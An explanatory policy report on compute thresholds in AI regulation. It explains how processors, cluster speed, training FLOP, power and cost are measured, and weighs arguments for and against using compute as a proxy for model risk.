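# Processor counts and compute thresholds in AI policy

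## What compute thresholds are and the terms they use

A compute threshold is a quantity of computing power above which a legal duty, licence, restriction or entitlement applies. One example is "100,000 advanced AI processors", from the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a strategy for building up AI computing in Europe. The plan proposed a class of very large sites called AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 such processors. The best of the EU's existing "AI factories" had up to 25,000, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. Governments also set thresholds in other units. Some laws set the threshold by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), and US export rules use the speed of individual chips.

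The European phrase has no definite meaning until a reader knows which chips count as advanced AI processors, how fast they are, what kind of network connects them and what legal consequence follows from having 100,000 of them. Even specialists have trouble deciding which chips to count. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The first to pass 100,000 AI chips was Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer, but the researchers were unsure whether to count its chips because they serve mainly as general-purpose processors.

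A site's computing power depends on the speed of its chips as well as their number. In January 2019, the leading machine with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built with 200,000 newer Nvidia chips. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit and more than fifty times the performance. A site with 100,000 of Summit's chips would therefore be seven or eight times slower than one with 100,000 of Colossus's, but both would meet a threshold based only on having 100,000 chips.

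### Processors and clusters

An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) works through varied instructions, a few at a time. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. Each of these multiplications breaks down into many small, independent calculations, which an AI processor does side by side on thousands of simple arithmetic units. The most common AI processor is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers first developed for drawing images. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI. Google designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

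When Pilz and colleagues came across an unfamiliar chip, they looked for arithmetic units dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, support for the short number formats used in AI training, and memory fast enough to keep those units supplied with data. They also checked whether anyone had trained a notable model on it. These criteria do not define an "advanced" processor, a term that laws define differently or not at all.

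One processor is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among thousands. The processors have to exchange results at every training step before the next can begin, so a slow network leaves expensive processors idle. A cluster is a set of processors with a network fast enough for them to work on one task. With ordinary network connections, the same processors would have the same theoretical speed but be much less useful for training.

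A poor network can be replaced, though. Pilz and colleagues estimate that this costs roughly 10 to 20 per cent as much as the whole machine, which is partly why they included badly connected sites in their dataset. For practical reasons, they treated all the AI chips on one contiguous campus as a single machine, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses.

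### Training, inference and the two ways of counting

Training sets a model's parameters. The model makes predictions about a vast quantity of text, images or other data, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run occupies a cluster for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the model after training, for example to answer a question, and it continues for as long as the model has users.

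Companies often use the same chips for training and inference, but training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for sale in China. The H20 has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip released in 2022, but Pilz and colleagues report that the two perform comparably on some inference work. A threshold based on arithmetic speed is therefore a better guide to what a machine can train than to how many users it can serve.

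Arithmetic itself comes in two measures with confusingly similar names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed and describes a chip or a cluster. FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of work and describes a training run, whose total is its training compute. The relation is the one between a car's speed and the distance it has covered:

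training compute = number of processors × peak FLOP/s of each × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak performance is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Pilz and colleagues assume it averages 40 per cent.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the same run in about 290 days. Both would use the same training compute, but only the larger cluster would come near a threshold of 100,000 processors. A threshold set in processors or FLOP/s applies to a facility regardless of how its owner uses it, so the larger cluster's status would not change if it spent the whole year on inference and never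 trained a model. A threshold set in FLOP applies to a model, wherever its developer trained it.

Facilities also tend to be much larger than any one training run requires. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the biggest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs at the time needed. The estimate excludes the experiments that precede a final run.

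### Number precision and the supercomputer ranking

A speed in FLOP/s is incomplete without the precision of the numbers used. Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number in the usual format has about three. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, and a 4-bit format only 16. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice of precision to choosing between writing "$15,228,349,053.84" and "$15 billion". Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. An H100, for example, handles about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

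Scientific simulations generally need high-precision numbers, because a small rounding error in a model of the climate or of a nuclear weapon can grow over millions of steps. AI models need less precision because their outputs depend on a huge number of small contributions, and a small error in each does limited harm. Developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, switched to 16-bit numbers late in that decade, and seemed to be moving to 8-bit numbers by 2025. Some run finished models with 4-bit numbers.

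This is why an AI machine and a scientific supercomputer can look similar on one measure and very different on another. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a test called LINPACK. Microsoft's Eagle, which contains H100s, scores 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a quarter more than the 4.4 × 10^17 of Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Pilz and colleagues calculate that Eagle's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10^18.

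LineShine, the current leader of the list, is an even clearer case. This Chinese machine, built entirely from CPUs, entered the list in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), ahead of the American machine El Capitan at 1.809. On a companion test that allows lower-precision numbers, El Capitan came first with 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine fourth with 7.92, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

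Even with a better test, the list would be a poor guide to AI computing, because the owners of the largest AI machines mostly stay off it. Entry is voluntary, and a company that runs the benchmark has to interrupt its cluster's paying work and reveal information to competitors. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls the exercise a distraction for the builders of private clusters. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions, though LineShine has since appeared. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 machines were new in November 2026, the fewest since the list began. Construction has not slowed, but the new hardware is going into AI data centres. According to 翁, five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

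### How large the leading sites are

Developers keep building bigger clusters because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. With more operations, a developer can train a model with more parameters on more data, and prediction errors have fallen fairly steadily as both increase. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues count that growth among the main causes of progress in AI. The tendency has exceptions because better training methods can get more capability from the same number of operations.

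The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. To compare sites with different chips it uses the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's peak performance as a multiple of one H100. In late November 2026 its five largest sites by computing capacity, all in the United States, were these:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware (MW) |
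|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

The ranking of data centres depends on the unit used, since New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity. Sites outside the United States are smaller. For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

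Compared with these figures, 100,000 is no longer a large number. It was the world record in September 2024, when the first Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. By February 2025, two months before the Commission published its plan, the record was 200,000. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 is now almost fifteen times as large as the first Colossus was in September 2024.

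H100-equivalents are easy to confuse with physical chips. In September 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was approaching 1.44 million GPUs in operation. That is close to the figure for Colossus 2 in the table, but only by coincidence. Morales counts physical chips across the whole company, while Epoch AI converts the chips at one site into multiples of the H100, an older chip.

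A data centre is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them. Operators can also split a site among many users and tasks. The table therefore gives an upper limit on what each site could devote to a single training run. Its numbers are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an 80% chance that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

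### What governments use thresholds for

Governments attach four kinds of legal consequences to compute thresholds, one of which is a safety duty. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, running at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would reach that threshold in about three days.

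A reporting requirement is lighter because a company only has to tell the government what it is doing. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second.

Thresholds can also restrict exports or access. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports of AI chips to slow China's progress in AI, using limits based on chip performance. An exporter has to know whether a chip needs a licence before anyone installs it in a cluster, so the size of the buyer's data centre or the training compute of a future model would not work as the main test. Nvidia responded to the controls by designing chips for the Chinese market, including the H20.

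Finally, a threshold can qualify a project for public support. A consortium that wants public money therefore gains by reaching the threshold and by counting its processors as generously as the rules permit, whereas a chip maker facing export limits gains by staying below them. The EU's gigafactories are one example of projects that must qualify in this way. Hosts of the smaller AI factories can already receive EU money for up to half the cost of buying and running a supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*, and in January 2026 the Council amended the same programme to provide for gigafactories.

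## Deciding whether computing power should trigger the duty

When a government subsidises AI data centres, it is paying for computing power, which a threshold in processors measures directly. Legislators who attach a safety duty to training compute, by contrast, are worried about what a model could do, such as help an amateur make a weapon or break into computer networks. They can't measure that, so they use the number of training operations as a proxy. The argument over compute thresholds is about how good this proxy is and how much a law can safely rely on it.

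### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the proxy in detail, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusions. Both start from scaling laws, which describe how prediction error (or "loss") falls steadily as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. More people also come to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

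Each step in this chain only roughly predicts the next. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill improves suddenly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and Pistillo and colleagues report that performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

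Supporters of a compute threshold defend it for its practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned number of parameters and the quantity of data. This matters for duties that must apply during training, such as protecting a model from theft. Compute is also a single number that means the same on any hardware, whereas there is no agreed measure of some other factors, such as the quality of training data.

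Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the computing for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Few universities or start-ups could pay for the larger run, but more will be able to as chips get cheaper.

Finally, the measure is hard to cheat. With a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, whereas a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Large training runs are also difficult to hide from the companies that own the chips. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing and could confirm a customer's total without seeing the model's design or data.

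Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and both papers conclude that it should serve as a first filter. A model above the threshold comes to the regulator's attention and undergoes closer testing. The test results, not the operation count, then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Some precautions can apply from the start, provided the developer may drop any that prove unnecessary. The EU's AI Act follows roughly this pattern. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities.

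Regulators in other fields use crude filters too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level, and investigates thoroughly only if it does.

### How well compute predicts capability

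Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link between compute and capability on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log(training compute) + release-period effect + developer effect + remainder for the individual model

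A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all models and 45 per cent among the 122 models from ten major developers. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between developers and between individual models.

Compute was much more closely linked to performance for the best models. It accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two. These percentages come from breaking down the scores of just two models, so they are weaker evidence than the sample of 809 might suggest. Still, they favour a threshold aimed at the most advanced models over one meant to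 sort models in general.

For models in the middle of the range, the variation that the equation leaves unexplained is a serious problem. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics, it would need 186 times as much. The two best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, are only a factor of ten apart, so a model can fall below a threshold and still outperform one well above it. Dangerous capabilities are also fairly narrow skills, so compute may predict them less well than it predicts general ability.

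Setting a threshold in advance requires a forecast, and forecasts from compute have a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports forecasts of the pass rate of Pythia-12B, a model trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, based on models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models had at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, and became unreliable below that. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a simple power law was the most robust of several ways to extrapolate benchmark scores, with an average error below 10 per cent over a wide range of starting points. A regulator could reasonably use such methods to forecast the performance of models trained with 10 to 100 times more compute, if training methods stay the same.

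Training methods have changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, both trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combthe results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, 1,324 scores in all, into a single scale of capability. On that scale o1-mini, at its highest setting, scored 2.16, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. The gap between o1-mini and GPT-4.5 is small, and a single score doesn't show what each model is particularly good at. But a threshold that captured only models as large as GPT-4.5 would have missed a much smaller one of about the same general ability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler had thought it unlikely that improvements after the main training run would let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

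These studies all measure benchmark scores, not harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that machine-learning research has not found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be catastrophically dangerous.

### Small models for biology and chemistry

Compute works worst as a proxy when applied to specialised scientific models. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with leading language models. According to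 Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

The US executive order of 2023 set a threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six without appearing decidedly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, even if the model could still work with biological sequences. Lowering the threshold further would cover many more laboratories, most of them doing harmless work.

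### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere when she wrote her essay, thinks compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which had more than twenty times as many parameters. Such gains come from better data, better training techniques and new architectures, which Hooker expects to keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve.

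Part of the reply is that parameter count doesn't measure compute, since training a small model on a lot of data can take more compute than its size suggests. The comparison is also with older models, whereas a filter is mainly meant to catch capabilities that no model has had before. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that these capabilities have consistently appeared first in the language models trained with the most compute. The results of Mertens and colleagues support that claim up to early 2025, though o1-mini doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

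Hooker also objects that the operation count ignores much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. Two models with the same training compute get the same legal treatment even if only one has had safety training. A developer can connect a finished model to a search engine, or let a user feed it whole books, with little or no additional training compute. A system may also combine several models, none of which reaches the threshold alone. Later testing can take all this into account when a model is above the threshold, but the objection still holds for systems whose models are all below it, because they are not tested.

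Her complaint that the laws say too little about how to count compute is easier to address. On one such question, she recommends counting the training of all the parts of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each input. Regulators can write such answers into guidance. Heim and Koessler add that training compute grows so quickly from year to year that small differences in counting method matter little.

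Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, compare them with others of the same type, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent. This guarantees a steady number of models to examine and needs no new legislation when the technology changes. However, unlike a compute threshold, it requires somebody to score every model before ranking them, including the thousands that pose no conceivable danger, and a developer can't know whether its model will be covered until it sees what everyone else has released. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, more modestly recommends complementary measures, dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting.

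### Ball's objections

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that businesses already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. He contrasts this with some US banking rules, which depend on how much capital a bank holds, because banks generally want to grow anyway. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), add that some developers might stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model than they otherwise would have.

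The leading companies have not behaved this way so far. They have used the compute they saved for larger runs, so training compute has kept growing. Stopping short of the threshold makes sense only for a developer that expects the duty to cost more than the extra capability is worth. That is unlikely if the duty is to file a reporting form, but plausible if it is to obtain a costly licence.

Ball also describes a dilemma for regulators. If they raise the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it where it is, it will cover more and more of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The best answer is that a rising threshold still brings the first model with a dangerous new capability under scrutiny, which gives governments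 and companies time to prepare defences before cheaper models catch up. But the threshold only helps with detection, and some other rule has to deal with the capability once it has spread to small models. Ball himself would allow reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

Ball's later article with Ketan Ramakrishnan is harder to answer. It starts from o1, which performs better the longer it runs on a problem. Part of o1's ability therefore comes from inference compute, which training thresholds don't count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could leave out the compute for later stages of training because it was usually about 1 per cent of that used in the main run. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing a year later, cite industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent. They ask whether a legal total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run, or let a model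 go on learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

Transformer suggests counting compute from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which o1 relied on) or even inference, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It concedes that the last option is "a bit of a fudge". That option would also lose some of the advantage of using compute, since a developer would have to test a model to learn whether the law applied.

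Other dangers have little to do with the size of any model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together on a task. A duty that concerns only how a company handles each large model would not cover these risks. But legislators can make the duty broader than its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law in which one large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation.

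In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball raised the problem of training spread over many sites. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have made data centres check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. If a developer divides a training run among several providers, each may see only a small part of it. Transformer replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument is persuasive for established companies, but less persuasive for a state-backed group or a loose network of volunteers.

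### False alarms and missed models

A filter can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Later testing takes effort but corrects a false alarm. A miss goes uncorrected because nobody tests the models that the filter lets through.

Several of the objections are about false alarms. Compute doesn't reflect safety training, many large models will prove harmless, and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. These are good reasons not to ban or license models based on compute alone, but a regulator can still use compute to choose which models to examine. If the threshold selects too many, though, the regulator may examine none of them properly.

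The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it misses some dangerous models. Specialised biological tools, small reasoning models and groups of cooperating models can all be dangerous below any threshold that still exempts most developers. Defenders' description of compute as "only a filter" does not answer this objection, because the filter fails completely for biological tools and works for general-purpose models only if new capabilities keep appearing first in very large training runs. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the approach behind that pattern, ever-larger initial training, was ending. Small reasoning models are a less serious gap if the company that makes them also trains large ones, as OpenAI did, and the law covers the whole company.

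### The alternatives

Heim and Koessler gave provisional ratings to eleven possible triggers. The table compares three of these with developer spending, which they did not rate. The entries for spending are this report's judgement, drawing on Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for using it as a trigger.

| Criterion | Training compute | Capability tests | Number of users | Developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
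| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | Indirect: identifies companies, not models |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Fairly high, once the law defines AI research |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium | High | Medium: a company might split up or reclassify costs |
| Available before training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium | Medium | Fairly high, through accounts |
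| Correlation with developer's cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | Direct |

The rating for evasion of a compute threshold dates from before o1 and now looks generous.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to commission a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he too asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks, regardless of its cost and compute. A combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues could make such a definition more workable, since it predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete. Yet tests show what a model can do more reliably than what it can't, and results change with the wording of a prompt. If a bad result triggers the duty, developers also have a reason not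 to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject capability triggers partly on this ground, although they don't favor compute thresholds either. Testing every new model would also be expensive for start-ups, so even a law based on capabilities needs a cheap way to choose which models to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. Drug regulators, in contrast, can approve products one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. A company trigger would cover OpenAI's small models as well as its large ones, and legislators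 would probably have to revise it less often than a compute threshold. But spending, like compute, is a proxy. The trigger would not cover a developer that matched the leading models for $200 million, or nearly any maker of biological tools.

The number of users is a good trigger for duties about harms that grow with use, such as widespread errors or biased answers. The AI Act lists it among the criteria for designating a model. But a trigger based on users comes too late if someone steals the model before release, and the number of users is a poor indicator of whether a model could help design a weapon.

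Combining compute with other criteria can fix particular faults of a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to catch the most capable models, or user numbers to catch the most widely used. California's 2025 law bases its heavier duties on both training compute and the developer's revenue. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that New York's law, as it stood in early 2026, combined compute with the cost of that compute and also covered smaller models trained on a covered model's outputs. A law that requires both high compute and high revenue covers fewer models than a compute threshold alone, which helps small companies but leaves out even more of the dangerous models. More models are covered if either high compute or proven capability is enough.

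### Matching the trigger to the duty

Legislators can decide whether a compute trigger is defensible by asking the following questions about the duty they have in mind.

1. Is computing power itself the subject of the rule? It is in subsidies for data centres, limits on chip exports and identity checks on large cloud customers. Compute is then a natural trigger, and the remaining work is to choose the unit and the number.

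2. Does the duty have to start before or during training? Notifying the government and protecting a model from theft both do. Capability tests and user numbers are not yet available, so the choice is between compute, the developer's spending and a combination of them.

3. How much harm does a false alarm do? Registration costs little, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for procedural duties of this type. Compute is also enough to require testing, or precautions that a developer can later drop. It is not enough for a lasting restriction or a ban on release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the opposite view and proposes compute thresholds for pausing development,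 because tests can overlook unknown ways for a model to fail. That position makes sense only for someone who thinks a single missed danger could be irreversible and is willing to stop many harmless projects to avoid it.

4. Would the dangerous models fall below any practical threshold? For biological design tools they would, and the law should refer to the type of model or its abilities instead. For small general-purpose models from large developers, it can cover the whole company.

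5. Does the harm come from how people use the system? Discrimination in hiring or lending can result from a model of any size, so the duty should depend on the use.

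## Choosing what to count

Legislators who use computing power to decide when a rule applies must also choose how to measure it. Existing and recent rules use five measures: the number of processors, the speed of a cluster, the total operations used to train a model, electrical power, and money. These tend to rise together because more processors usually mean more speed, more electricity and higher costs. But they apply to different things, and regulators learn them at different times and from different people.

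| Unit | What it regulates | When the number is known | Who has the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | A site, or a sale of chips | When the owner orders the chips | The owner and the chip seller | EU gigafactories (100,000 processors) |
| Cluster speed | A machine | When the owner has chosen the chips and the network | The owner | US Executive Order 14110, now revoked (10^20 operations per second) |
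| Training operations | A model | Roughly before training, exactly only afterwards | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | The EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) |
| Electrical power | A site | Before construction, when the operator arranges a grid connection | The operator and the electricity utility | A US executive order of July 2025 (100 MW) |
| Money | A firm, a project or a model | As a budget beforehand, exactly once the bills are in | The firm and its auditors | New York's AI law (cost of training compute) |

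### 100,000 H100s in all five units

The site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example has a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below 10^20. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 10^25 operations in about 3 days, 10^26 in about 29 days, and about 1.2 × 10^27 in a year of continuous training.

Power and cost are harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, needed about 300 MW in March 2025 and that its hardware cost about $7 billion. Half of that, for 100,000 chips, is 150 MW and $3.5 billion. The power figure includes cooling. The cost figure includes networking and ordinary CPUs but not the building or any power plant, and it is much less certain than the power figure. Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 per cent of cases, so the hardware for 100,000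 H100s might have cost anywhere from $1.2 billion to $10.5 billion.

| Unit | The site's figure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 100,000 | 100,000 (EU gigafactories) | On the line |
| Cluster speed | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic | 10^20 (Executive Order 14110) | 1 per cent short, but far above in 8-bit arithmetic |
| Training operations | Anything from zero to 1.2 × 10^27 a year | 10^25 for one model (EU AI Act) | Depends on what the owner trains |
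| Electrical power | About 150 MW | 100 MW of new load (US order of July 2025) | Above, if all the load is new |
| Money | About $3.5 billion for hardware; about $70 million of computing for one run of 10^26 | $100 million of computing for one model (California's vetoed SB 1047) | One run of 10^26 falls short |

Heim and Koessler estimate that the training run would cost $70 million at 2024 rental prices. This is a fiftieth of the hardware cost because the run uses the site for only a month of the chips' working life.

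### Number of processors

A processor count is the easiest of the five numbers to check. The owner's purchase order and the seller's invoice both show it, and an inspector can walk through the building and compare them with what is installed. Nobody has to agree on a numerical precision or a utilisation rate. Applicants to a subsidy programme such as the EU's gigafactories can also commit to a count before they build anything.

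The weakness of a chip count is that chips differ so much in speed. An applicant for a subsidy can reach a threshold of 100,000 chips cheaply by buying slow ones. 100,000 of Nvidia's H20s are roughly as fast as 14,000 H100s. A company trying to stay below a limit would instead buy fewer, faster chips. US export rules allow for these differences by rating each chip on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

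Counts still appeal to officials, even in export control. The Trump administration circulated a draft chip-export rule based on processor counts, then withdrew it in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security.

### Cluster speed

A threshold in FLOP/s accounts for chip speed. It can also include a network condition that limits it to processors that can work together on one task. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used this kind of threshold to find the largest machines in the country.

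Under the order's text, as published by GovInfo, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report it to the federal government, along with its location and total computing power. The Secretary of Commerce was to define these clusters and update the definition regularly. Until then, a cluster had to be reported if it met three conditions:

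- its machines were together in a single data centre;
- a data-centre network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", meaning that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines links them;
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order used the theoretical maximum, so an owner could not avoid the threshold by running the chips slowly. But it did not specify a number precision, and the number of chips needed depends on it. In 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is twice as fast, it needs about 50,000. Nvidia also advertises speeds "with sparsity", which are twice as high again. The chip reaches them only when half of the numbers in certain positions are zero and it can skip them.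 Someone who counted 8-bit operations with sparsity would need only about 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the 16-bit number.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) settled part of this question by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as is usual in the industry. But it did not name a precision. Since developers were starting to train in 8-bit arithmetic, an owner of 60,000 H100s could not have been sure whether the rule applied.

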